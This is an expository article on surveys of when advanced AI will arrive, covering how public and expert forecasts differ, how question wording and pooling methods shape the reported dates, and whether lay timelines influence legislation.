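# Public forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and their effect on policy

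## What an AI timeline is and how surveys ask for one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Researchers have collected timelines from AI experts since at least 2009 and from the American public since at least 2017, and the two groups' forecasts can differ by decades. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov conducted in June 2018. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform the median person at almost every economically relevant task by 2026 (chapter *High-level machine intelligence*). Two years earlier, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had asked AI researchers a similar question for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the researchers' answers gave a 50% chance by 2061.

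The 35-year gap between 2026 and 2061 could matter a good deal to policy if voters' expectations influence lawmakers. Whether it does depends partly on what the two dates refer to and how researchers derived them from about 2,350 questionnaires.

### The levels of capability

Most of these surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), who surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined it as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues started from that definition but made it stricter, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The YouGov survey used a definition in between, with machines beating the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks,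 and told respondents to ignore jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury.

So the public's 2026 and the researchers' 2061 are forecasts of different events, and the event the public had in mind would normally come first. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains much of the gap, because they think the gap is too large and because Americans also gave early dates in a 2017 pilot survey. But the pilot asked about systems with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is no stricter than the 2018 wording, so it cannot show how the public would have answered if given the researchers' definition.

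Rewording a survey question in a way that should make no difference can move the forecast date by decades. The researcher surveys also ask some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. They do not know why the dates differ so much. One possible explanation is that the labor questions first ask people about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and have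 them think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, and some pollsters use the term without defining it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take it to mean systems that can match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. That is close to HLMI, though looser than the researchers' version. They also warn that framing can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

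The most exacting definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that a survey in April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. This definition does not require robotics, whereas a machine that does "every task" more cheaply than people would also have to do physical work such as folding laundry and wiring houses.

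Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The researcher surveys cover it indirectly, by asking how likely AI is to become vastly better than humans within some time after HLMI. The median answer for two years after HLMI was 10% in both 2016 and 2023, and the median for thirty years after was 60% in 2023. A typical researcher therefore does not treat a date for HLMI as a date for superintelligence, and a poll that treats the two as the same event will be hard to compare with these surveys.

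### Whose forecasts

A lay forecast is a timeline from members of the general public, who are not chosen for their knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting. The 2018 respondents fit that description well because YouGov matched them to the adult population on age, gender, race and education.

The term "expert" is less settled. In the 2016 survey it meant anyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede that being experts in building AI may not make these people good at predicting it. The 339 experts in LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy organizations. The researchers sought out the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult.

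Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the 60 in LEAP earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran, mainly on geopolitical questions. Their skill at geopolitics has not fully carried over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it, AI experts by the least.

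LEAP puts the same questions to all three groups, so it is the cleanest comparison available. Its public panel of about 1,400 is still a little unusual, because it consists largely of people who had already stuck with demanding research projects. The median member spent 29 minutes on each survey. Weighting brings the panel into line with the US population on age, income, education and party, but it cannot correct for whatever makes someone willing to explain their forecasts in writing for eight dollars a time.

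### Two ways of asking

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen has, in effect, a curve in mind that gives the chance it will have happened by each future year. A survey can collect only a few points on that curve, and it can do so in two ways.

In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate how likely advanced AI is to exist by given years. The 2018 respondents used three sliders, running from 0% to 100%, to give the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. In a fixed-probability question, respondents are given probabilities and estimate when each will be reached. Müller and Bostrom asked experts by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, with a box to tick for "never".

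The two kinds of question get different answers, even from researchers who work with probability, although both sample the same curve and should agree. In the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The published figure of 2047 combines the two. Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2016, found no clear guidance on which framing predicts better, and averaged them.

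This bears on the opening comparison in a way that is easy to miss. The American public saw only fixed years, the framing that produced later dates among researchers. If ordinary people respond to it as researchers do, the framing was pushing the public's date later, and it came out at 2026 anyway. (Ordinary people may not respond as researchers do, and what they do with a slider marked in percentages is a question in itself.)

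Some surveys ask for a year that applies only if AGI arrives. In spring 2026 LEAP asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster answers were 80% and 2047. The experts' 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so it doesn't mean that they expect AGI by 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so a forecaster with exactly the median expert answers gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050. Going by the experts' 75% year of 2065, which has the same condition, that forecaster reaches an even chance only in the late 2050s.

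### From many answers to one date

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates the two steps survey researchers use to turn thousands of answers into one date. Researchers first fit a curve to each person's points, then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls.

For the fitting, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb toward 100%. For the combining, they averaged. If $F_i(t)$ is the chance that person $i$ gives to HLMI existing by year $t$, the pooled forecast of $N$ people is

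$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t),$$

and the date that makes the headlines is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ crosses 50%. Zhang and Dafoe applied the same method to the public's answers so that the two dates would be comparable.

Suppose two people answer a survey in 2026. Ann gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2030 and 95% by 2040. Bob gives it 10% and 20%. Their average is 50% by 2030 and 57.5% by 2040, so the pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2030.

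Neither Ann nor Bob believes that. Ann thinks HLMI will very probably arrive before 2030, and the gamma curve through her two points passes 50% almost immediately after she answers the survey. Bob's curve reaches 50% around 2108. Averaging their two dates instead of their two curves would give 2067. The two methods use the same answers but give results 37 years apart, which is slightly more than the gap between the public and the researchers.

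Real surveys have thousands of respondents, which makes the pooled curve steadier, but the curve still doesn't represent any one person's opinion. The researchers' pooled forecast for HLMI was 2061, 45 years away, but those who took their first degree in Asia expected it in 30 years and those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74. The forecasts of LEAP's experts are similarly spread out. Murphy and colleagues calculate that about half of the variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also note that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way can produce a badly calibrated one.

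Other methods give different dates, though the difference is not always large. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of 289 machine learning researchers, gets 2060 from a single curve built from the medians of the fitted parameters, and the date varied somewhat under alternative methods. Müller and Bostrom reported the years that people wrote down. Across all their experts, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few distant answers can raise a mean considerably. A single year also doesn't show how slowly the estimated chance rises. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the median expert's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

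The sliders in the 2018 YouGov survey covered only 2028, 2038 and 2068. The figures for earlier years, including 2026, come from fitted gamma curves. These curves all eventually reach 100%, so the method cannot represent anyone who thinks HLMI will never arrive.

The figure most often cited from this survey for the American public is the published median for 2028, a 54% chance. About 13% of respondents chose "I don't know", and for summary figures Zhang and Dafoe replaced those answers with the average of everyone else's, which was also 54%. When all 2,000 answers are put in order, the replaced ones fall in the middle, so the published median is one of these filled-in values. Among respondents who did give a chance, the median falls in the band from 40% to 60%, so the difference is small.

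### From a forecast to a law

For lay forecasts to prompt a legislature to act sooner, several things have to happen in turn. People come to expect advanced AI soon, and become more concerned because it seems near. Their concern leads them to demand government action. That demand becomes salient, meaning that it affects how they judge politicians or vote. Finally, lawmakers notice and act sooner or more forcefully than they otherwise would have.

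Each of these steps can fail. Someone who expects AI to do a lot of good may be pleased to hear "2030". In the 2018 survey, about a third of respondents expected HLMI to be harmful on balance, and about a quarter expected it to be good. A worried person may want retraining for displaced workers, a faster race against China, or nothing from government at all. People also hold many views about what government should do that never affect their vote.

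The effect also shrinks at each step. Suppose a nearer date makes 20 people in 100 more concerned, half of those want a law, and one in five of those would vote on it, which leaves two people. The overall effect could be tiny even if a survey experiment (which gives randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers) found a solid effect at the first step. It could also be larger than this arithmetic suggests, since two voters in 100 decide some elections and lawmakers may act on what they think the public will care about next year.

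Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that public opinion had not yet shaped much of the conversation about AI. They expected that to change, because public sentiment had shaped American debates on immigration, trade and climate. Policymakers can also hear short timelines directly from experts, whom they routinely consult, as Murphy and colleagues observe. Sarma and colleagues, for example, tell officials that some credible forecasters place AGI within one to four years, and call this possibility "an argument for urgency". So when a legislature acts quickly, its speed alone is not enough to tell whose forecast influenced it, or whether any did.

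Legislative urgency here means how soon and how forcefully lawmakers act. Its signs include hearings, bills introduced, votes, and the dates on which laws take effect. A recorded vote is stronger evidence than a hearing or a new bill, because it commits members to a position, while a hearing takes little effort and a member can introduce a bill without expecting it to pass. The effective date may be the most telling sign for this subject, because it can be compared with a forecast. A law whose main duties begin in 2030 leaves ample time if HLMI arrives in 2047 but comes too late if it arrives in 2028. To attribute any of this to public timelines, one would also need some idea of what the same lawmakers would have done if their constituents had expected advanced AI much later.

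## Four views of whether public timelines matter to policy

Researchers who study opinion about AI disagree on whether public forecasts influence lawmakers. Some think that people who expect advanced AI soon will want laws sooner. Others think that hearing an early date barely changes what people want, that lawmakers take their sense of urgency from experts and incidents, or that most people have no forecast until a pollster asks for one. These three doubts are compatible, and each denies a different step between a forecast and a law.

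### Expectation creates demand

The Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks American attitudes toward AI, makes the most direct case that timelines matter. In 2023 it added questions about them to its national survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The median forecasts were 2 years for AGI, 5 for human-level AI and 5 for superintelligence. If people expect such systems within five years, the institute's authors write, policymakers "should expect greater public support for AI-related legislation in the near future". They make the argument in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has four premises:

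1. Much of the public expects very capable AI within about five years.
2. People give more weight to a problem they expect soon, and are readier to back laws that deal with it.
3. Lawmakers respond to what the public wants.
4. Lawmakers may have short timelines themselves, and would then give AI a higher priority whatever their constituents thought.

The last premise strengthens the case because policy then doesn't depend on pressure from voters. But if lawmakers act early because they happen to expect AGI as soon as everyone else does, the public's forecasts are evidence of what lawmakers believe and don't themselves affect policy.

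Research on delay gives some support to the idea that nearness adds weight. Trope and Liberman (2003), in *Temporal Construal*, review experiments in which people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, with the steepest drop at the start. If harms work the same way, moving AGI from 2060 to 2050 should change little, and moving it from 2035 to 2028 should change a lot. (They also note that people discount losses less steeply than gains, so a distant harm may keep much of its weight and have less to gain from an earlier date.)

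Wording alone can make a threat feel nearer. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* describes a field study of about 20,000 online news readers. Half saw a headline about drought by 2030, and half saw one about drought within seven years. The second headline got 25% more engagement. Clicking on an article is very different from supporting a law, but the same researchers found a similar effect on donations to protect an endangered species.

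*The Future as a Democratic Resource* (2025), an article in political theory, argues that beliefs about the future shape people's present priorities, and that shared visions of the future help people form a movement and stay committed to it through setbacks. By this reasoning, a public that expects AGI within a few years has something to organize around.

The AIMS answers are consistent with this. In the same 2023 survey, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast and 2.5% thought it too slow. Support was 69% for a six-month pause and 63% for a ban on AGI smarter than humans, although respondents trusted government less than any other part of the AI ecosystem, including companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses the same data, starts from the idea that perceived risk and trust affect how much people support regulation and how strong they want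 it to be. Short timelines and support for strict laws were both common in the same population, but these figures do not show that the people with the shortest timelines were the ones who wanted the laws, or that they wanted them because of their timelines.

### Dates leave people unmoved

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang doubt that people want laws sooner when a problem seems near. They told randomly chosen Americans that AI would eliminate jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates generally did not raise support for policies to deal with the job losses, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Menon and Zhang connect this to other research showing that making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily make them favor policies against it.

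Forecasts plausibly have little effect on public support for a law, because hearing "2028" instead of "2050" changes only when people expect advanced AI to arrive. Their support also depends on whether they think the harm will reach them, whether they think the law would work, and whether they trust the government to run it. People may not accept the new date, either. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn" in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

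Their result poses a problem for people who use construal level theory to make distant risks feel urgent. In this theory, Trope and Liberman propose that people picture distant events in terms of a few abstract features and near events in concrete detail. For example, a scientist might think of next year's study as advancing science, and of today's as entering the data collected this morning. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) applies the idea to four kinds of distance: in time, in space, between oneself and other people, and between the real and the hypothetical.

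Climate researchers inferred from the theory that making climate change feel close and concrete should make people readier to act, because people who see it as distant may think about it too vaguely to see what they could do (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019, *Climate Change From a Distance*). By the same reasoning, a worker who hears that advanced AI will arrive in 2060 pictures automation in general. If she hears 2028 instead, she pictures her own employer canceling her contract, and should then want the government to do something.

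In Trope and Liberman's theory, however, an event looks worse from close up only if its details are worse than its gist. For example, "cheating" sounds worse than "peeking at a neighbor's exam to compare answers," so they predict that the act will seem worse when it is further in the future. Advanced AI could well be similar. "Machines that outperform people at everything" sounds more alarming than another software update at work, so a near date could make AI seem more ordinary.

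The basic link between distance and abstraction has also replicated poorly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports tests by 78 laboratories on 11,775 people. To test distance in time, the laboratories repeated a well-known 1998 experiment, asking 2,941 participants to choose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday activities. Distance in time made answers more abstract by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original. The study did not test the further effects of distance, so nearness might still affect people's views of policy by a route other than abstraction.

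Climate researchers have tried several such routes, without much success. Wang and colleagues found in one survey that Australians who felt close to climate change did more about it, but the results of a second survey were less consistent. In their experiment with 319 people, making climate change seem closer did not increase donations or other action. If anything, the people for whom it seemed further off did more. Perhaps closeness and concern go together in surveys because people who already care about climate change come to see it as near. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, reports that many of the encouraging findings in the wider literature are correlations, and that there is little evidence that reducing distance works on its own.

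Vividness doesn't seem to raise support for policy either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, a letter from an unnamed future person or a letter presented as from their own future child. The letters raised empathy but not support for climate policy.

The closest climate parallel to an AI date is the "departure date", the year after which a place's climate will have left its historical range. Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, varied these dates for New York City and Singapore and found that their effect on readers depended on the readers' politics. Among Americans, nearness in space and distance in time mattered for conservatives. A nearer date may therefore influence some people but not others, or have the opposite of the intended effect on some,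 and a small average effect can hide these differences.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public partly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. They find that people do become more concerned when the harm is concrete and close to home. A supporter of Menon and Zhang can accept this, since a harm can be close to home without having a predicted date.

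### Lawmakers follow insiders and events

Even if every voter had a firm forecast and wanted action on it, lawmakers might still choose which problems to take up for other reasons. Political scientists usually explain this through agenda-setting. A legislature can attend to only a few problems at a time, so the key question is how a problem gets onto its agenda.

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a leading version of this view from interviews with people in and around the US government in the late 1970s. He argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that a law becomes possible when the three come together in a "policy window". A new administration or a disaster can open a window, but it soon closes, which favors whoever already has a proposal drafted. Kingdon counted the national mood among the political conditions, but he thought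 specialists mostly shaped the proposals.

Applied to AI, the argument would be that lawmakers have little ability to judge for themselves when AGI will arrive, so they ask researchers, companies and their own advisers. The same people, along with advocacy groups, draft the bills. When an incident or scandal makes AI a pressing subject for a while, lawmakers take up whichever bills are ready. The laws and their timing would therefore be much the same whether the public expected AGI in 2028 or in 2060.

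The public's views may come from the same insiders. *Public Opinion and Participation*, an overview of research on AI opinion, includes work on how media coverage and the statements of prominent people influence which aspects of AI the public finds important or worrying. The best-known general model of this process is the political scientist John Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model. People receive messages from political elites if they pay attention, and accept the ones that fit their values. When a pollster calls, they sample from the messages they have accepted. If that is right, voters and lawmakers might both expect advanced AI in 2030 because they have heard the same chief executive predict it. Polls and bills would then match even though public pressure had not influenced the bills.

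A rival body of research finds that policy does track public opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion and policy between 1935 and 1979. The two usually moved in the same direction, most reliably when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient, and they judged that opinion affected policy more than the reverse. But three decades later, Page and Martin Gilens studied 1,779 policy cases and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect after accounting for the preferences of affluent people and organized interest groups.

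Both findings can be true, because average and affluent citizens often want the same thing, and policy then follows both. What the findings imply for AI depends on how salient AI is and whether richer people's timelines differ from everyone else's, both of which may change.

Zaller also later qualified his model, writing that his book had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that people may be unable to express to a pollster. He had in mind, among others, voters who react to the "nature of the times". Such a voter might have no view on AGI but vote against the incumbent after losing her job to software.

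Lawmakers' own expectations are harder to find out. Dreksler, Law and colleagues report in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025) that the overwhelming majority of AI opinion studies look at American adults in general rather than groups such as policymakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) is an exception, with survey waves in 2022 and 2023.

### The question produces the answer

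The public may also have no forecast for anyone to follow or ignore. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people who respond to a survey question have no opinion on it and answer only to oblige the interviewer. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

Converse's evidence came from a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, and 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. Gradual changes of mind could not easily explain this. If people were drifting, their answers four years apart should have matched less well than their answers two years apart, and the two matched about equally. Converse concluded that a small group had fixed views and that everyone else answered more or less at random. If a share $p$ of people have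 fixed views and the rest toss a coin, the share taking the same side twice is

$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p).$$

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives $p = 0.3$, so about 70% of the answers would be noise.

Other researchers accepted the instability but disputed the explanation. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 article based on the same panel, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had real attitudes, because real attitudes can produce answers that vary. Christopher Achen argued that people had steady views but gave inconsistent answers because the questions were vague. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, asked several hundred people what had come to mind as they considered policy questions. Almost everyone had something relevant to say, but over two interviews a month apart, about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides of an issue.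 They concluded that people hold a mix of partly conflicting considerations, and that their answers depend on which of these the question brings to mind.

As an argument about AI timelines, the view is this:

1. People's answers are least stable on matters remote from their daily lives. (Converse found the most stability on party loyalty and on questions about visible social groups.)
2. The year in which machines will reach some level of intelligence is about as remote a question as pollsters ask.
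3. So the answers depend mostly on the wording, the options and whatever the respondent last heard.
4. An answer that did not exist before the interview cannot have influenced a vote or a letter to Congress.

Some survey findings about AI support this view. Dreksler and colleagues find that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame questions, and that many surveys assume familiarity with AI without measuring it. They also caution that people's attitudes toward AI do not show how they will act politically. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reports that many people hold mixed or inconsistent views, and worry more about AI's effect on employment in general than on their own livelihoods.

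The AIMS survey asked when AGI would arrive without defining AGI. It also found that 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. Those figures add up to 108%, so the wording must have changed some of the answers.

The argument is weakest at its last step. Someone who can only guess whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2045 may still feel that AI is moving too fast, and that feeling could affect her vote. If Achen was right, she may even have a steady expectation that surveys fail to capture.

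### Where the four views part

The disagreements come down to seven questions:

1. Do people hold a forecast at all, or do they answer the wording of the question? Anyone who thinks that expectation creates demand needs at least a rough expectation that outlasts the interview.
2. Does the public expect advanced AI sooner or later than experts do? If the dates are much the same, public timelines add little to what lawmakers can learn from a briefing.
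3. How much do news, fiction and company predictions shape lay expectations? The more they do, the more likely it is that voters and lawmakers are repeating the same sources.
4. How much do use of AI, politics and background shape them? Elites would find it harder to shift an expectation that people had formed from their own experience.
5. Does a nearer date make people want the government to act? The Sentience Institute's authors expect that it does, and Menon and Zhang found little sign of it.
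6. Whose expectations do lawmakers hear, and do they share them? Both the insider account and the Sentience Institute's suggestion about lawmakers' personal timelines depend on the answer.
7. What moved AI bills in 2025 and 2026? Incidents, lobbying, expert warnings and public opinion are all candidates, and more than one of them may have been at work on the same bill.

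## Whether people hold a forecast at all, or answer the question's wording

At face value, the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey shows that the median American in mid-2023 expected AGI within two years. In a Swedish survey a year later, 72% of those who answered thought AI would never do every job as well as people do. Americans and Swedes may well differ, but much of this gap comes from how the questions were asked and how the answers were counted.

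### Two years, or never

The American dates come from a survey that Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Between May and July 2023, they asked 1,099 adults to guess "how many years from now" each of several kinds of AI would exist. Respondents could enter a number or say that it already existed or never would, but they could not say that they were unsure. The institute's medians, two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence, leave out the "never" answers.

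The survey defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" for its respondents, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI or superintelligence. Anthis and colleagues kept definitions to a minimum to spare people mental effort and to limit the influence of their own word choices. Those are reasonable aims, but the resulting dates were inconsistent. Respondents put AGI and human-level AI three years apart, though specialists use the terms to mean roughly the same thing. They also gave the same date for human-level AI and superintelligence, which are very different. Perhaps many people, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, took "artificial general intelligence" to mean a general-purpose chatbot.

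The form of the question also matters, because "how many years from now" presupposes that the event will happen. The institute's other 2023 wave asked 1,169 people about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. Asked how many years away it was, only 10% answered "never", while 90% gave a number or said it already existed. But when asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with "not sure" as an option, 38.2% said yes, 23.8% said no and 38.0% were not sure. So at least half of the respondents gave a timeline for something they would not say was possible. Anthis and colleagues caution that the two questions are not directly comparable, since only one offered "not sure", but that difference is relevant to whether people hold a forecast at all. Elon University's poll of 1,005 American adults in July 2025 likewise found the public more likely than experts to answer "don't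 know" about AI's future effects.

The Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) asked people whether AI would lead to each of six developments before asking when. Respondents chose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to", and only those who chose "will lead to" then picked a period, from less than one year to more than twenty. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online, and mailed a paper version to those who had not replied after several reminders. They collected 1,026 responses between June and October 2024, a rate of 25.4%. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

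Most respondents (82.6%) expected major medical advances. Far fewer expected a big rise in unemployment (40.9%), a big improvement in living standards (40.3%) or serious damage to democracy (38.7%). About a third (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Fors Connolly and colleagues use this last item as their measure of AGI and report that 12% expected it within ten years.

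These figures show what happens when "never" answers drop out. If a share $c$ of all respondents expects an event within ten years and a share $n$ says it will never happen, then the share of date-givers who expect it within ten years is

$$\frac{c}{1-n}.$$

With $c = 0.12$ and $1 - n = 0.284$, the result is 42%. (The published breakdown by period adds up to 13.1% within ten years, apparently because the 12% omits the few who said less than one year. Using 13.1% gives 46%.) The median shifts even more, from "never" among all respondents to just inside the 11-to-15-year band among the Swedes who gave a date. A report in the AIMS style could therefore have said that Swedes expect human-level AI in about eleven years.

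The AIMS medians are not necessarily wrong by a similar amount, because dropping "never" answers moves a median a lot when 72% of people give them but only a little when 10% do. If Americans were about as unlikely to say "never" about AGI as about sentient AI, the question's wording distorted the medians more than dropping those answers did, because it made "never" an awkward answer.

The Swedish wording probably had the opposite effect. "All types of jobs" resembles "full automation of labor", which AI researchers put decades later than HLMI, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that it made their respondents more skeptical too. One sign is that more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines to match humans at every job. These beliefs can be consistent, since a machine might outwit everyone and still be worse than a human at nursing. But the phrase makes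 it natural to look for one job that a machine couldn't do.

### Three kinds of Swede

Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their expectations, using latent class analysis. This method assumes that respondents belong to a few unobserved types, each with its own probability of saying yes to each question, and finds the types that best reproduce the answers. The researchers left out the question about jobs because human-level AI is neither good nor bad in itself, and fitted the model to the other five questions. One statistical criterion favored three types and another favored four. They chose three because that model was simpler and easier to interpret, so the boundaries between the groups are partly a matter of judgment.

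Nearly all of the optimists (46.7% of respondents) expected medical advances, and most expected better living standards. Few expected harm, with 21% foreseeing mass unemployment and 11% uncontrollable superintelligence. The ambivalents (42.2%) also expected medical advances, but about two-thirds or more expected each of the three harms. The skeptics (11.2%) expected little benefit or harm. Only a third expected AI to bring major medical advances, and none expected it to improve living standards.

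Education was the strongest predictor of which group someone belonged to. People with some education after secondary school had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics, and 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI as good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics. Odds are the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other, so these ratios overstate the difference in percentages. Men were more often ambivalent than women, and age had no significant overall effect.

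The same characteristics were only weakly related to the dates people gave. Education and gender did not correlate significantly with when people expected any of the six developments. Older respondents gave somewhat earlier dates for mass unemployment and superintelligence, and people who claimed to know more about AI gave slightly later dates for superintelligence, but the strongest of these correlations was only 0.19 in size. The groups therefore differed much more in what they thought AI would do, and whether they liked it, than in when they expected it to happen. One would expect this pattern if people had attitudes to AI and then improvised the year.

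### Agreeing with both sides

In October 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll asked 1,770 American adults how likely they thought five predictions about AI were to come true at some point. The original tables show majorities for predictions that pull in opposite directions:

| Prediction | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% | 36% |
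| AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems like curing cancer | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 47% |

Since 61% and 64% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of respondents must have called both of the first two predictions likely. Both could come true, because a machine could equal people at every task without surpassing them. The conflict is sharper between the first prediction and the fourth, which at least 24% agreed with together, because it is hard to see how AI could become too intellectually advanced for humans to control without surpassing human intelligence. Many people may take "somewhat likely" to mean "quite possible", and it isn't a mistake to find two incompatible futures quite possible, but the two majorities still can't both be forecasts.

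Another explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose a share $a$ of respondents agrees with anything, and the rest answer sincerely about two exactly opposite statements, with a share $p$ of them believing the first. The two levels of agreement then add up to

$$\big[a + (1-a)p\big] + \big[a + (1-a)(1-p)\big] = 1 + a.$$

For the first and fourth predictions the sum is 1.24, so $a$ would be 24%, and the sincere respondents would be split almost evenly, 49 to 51. This estimate is rough because the statements aren't exact opposites, but it shows how a modest amount of automatic agreement can produce majorities for two opposing statements when the public is evenly divided.

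Between 53% and 64% of respondents thought each of the table's five predictions likely, a narrow range for futures as different as curing cancer and the end of humanity. In the previous question, only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so some people thought AI likely to destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly negative. That question let people answer "not sure" or "equally positive and negative". The question about predictions offered neither option, so people with no opinion had to pick a side.

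Pollsters can reduce acquiescence by having people choose between opposing statements, as the Swedish survey did. Agreement ranged from 28% to 83% across its six developments. The developments were different, so the comparison is loose, but Swedes appeared to judge each item separately.

### Five percent or one in fifteen million

The Forecasting Research Institute found out by accident how much the format for giving a probability can matter. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast existential risks. Alongside the tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, whom Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, describes as largely from the UK and the US. The institute presented its 2023 report, which contains the full results, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

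The median graduate gave humanity a 5% chance of going extinct by 2100, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance, after showing them examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. A member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller for the tournament's own participants.

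Probably most of these people had no number in mind, only a sense that extinction was very unlikely. On a percentage scale, 5% looks like a small number. When the format is "1 in X" and the examples include the odds of being struck by lightning or of a newborn growing up to be president, a person who wants to say "very unlikely" writes an X in the millions. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. The new format may also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may judge "1 in X" chances by the size of X, and take 1 in 700 to be a larger risk than 1 in 500. Someone making that mistake would write a larger X to express a larger risk.

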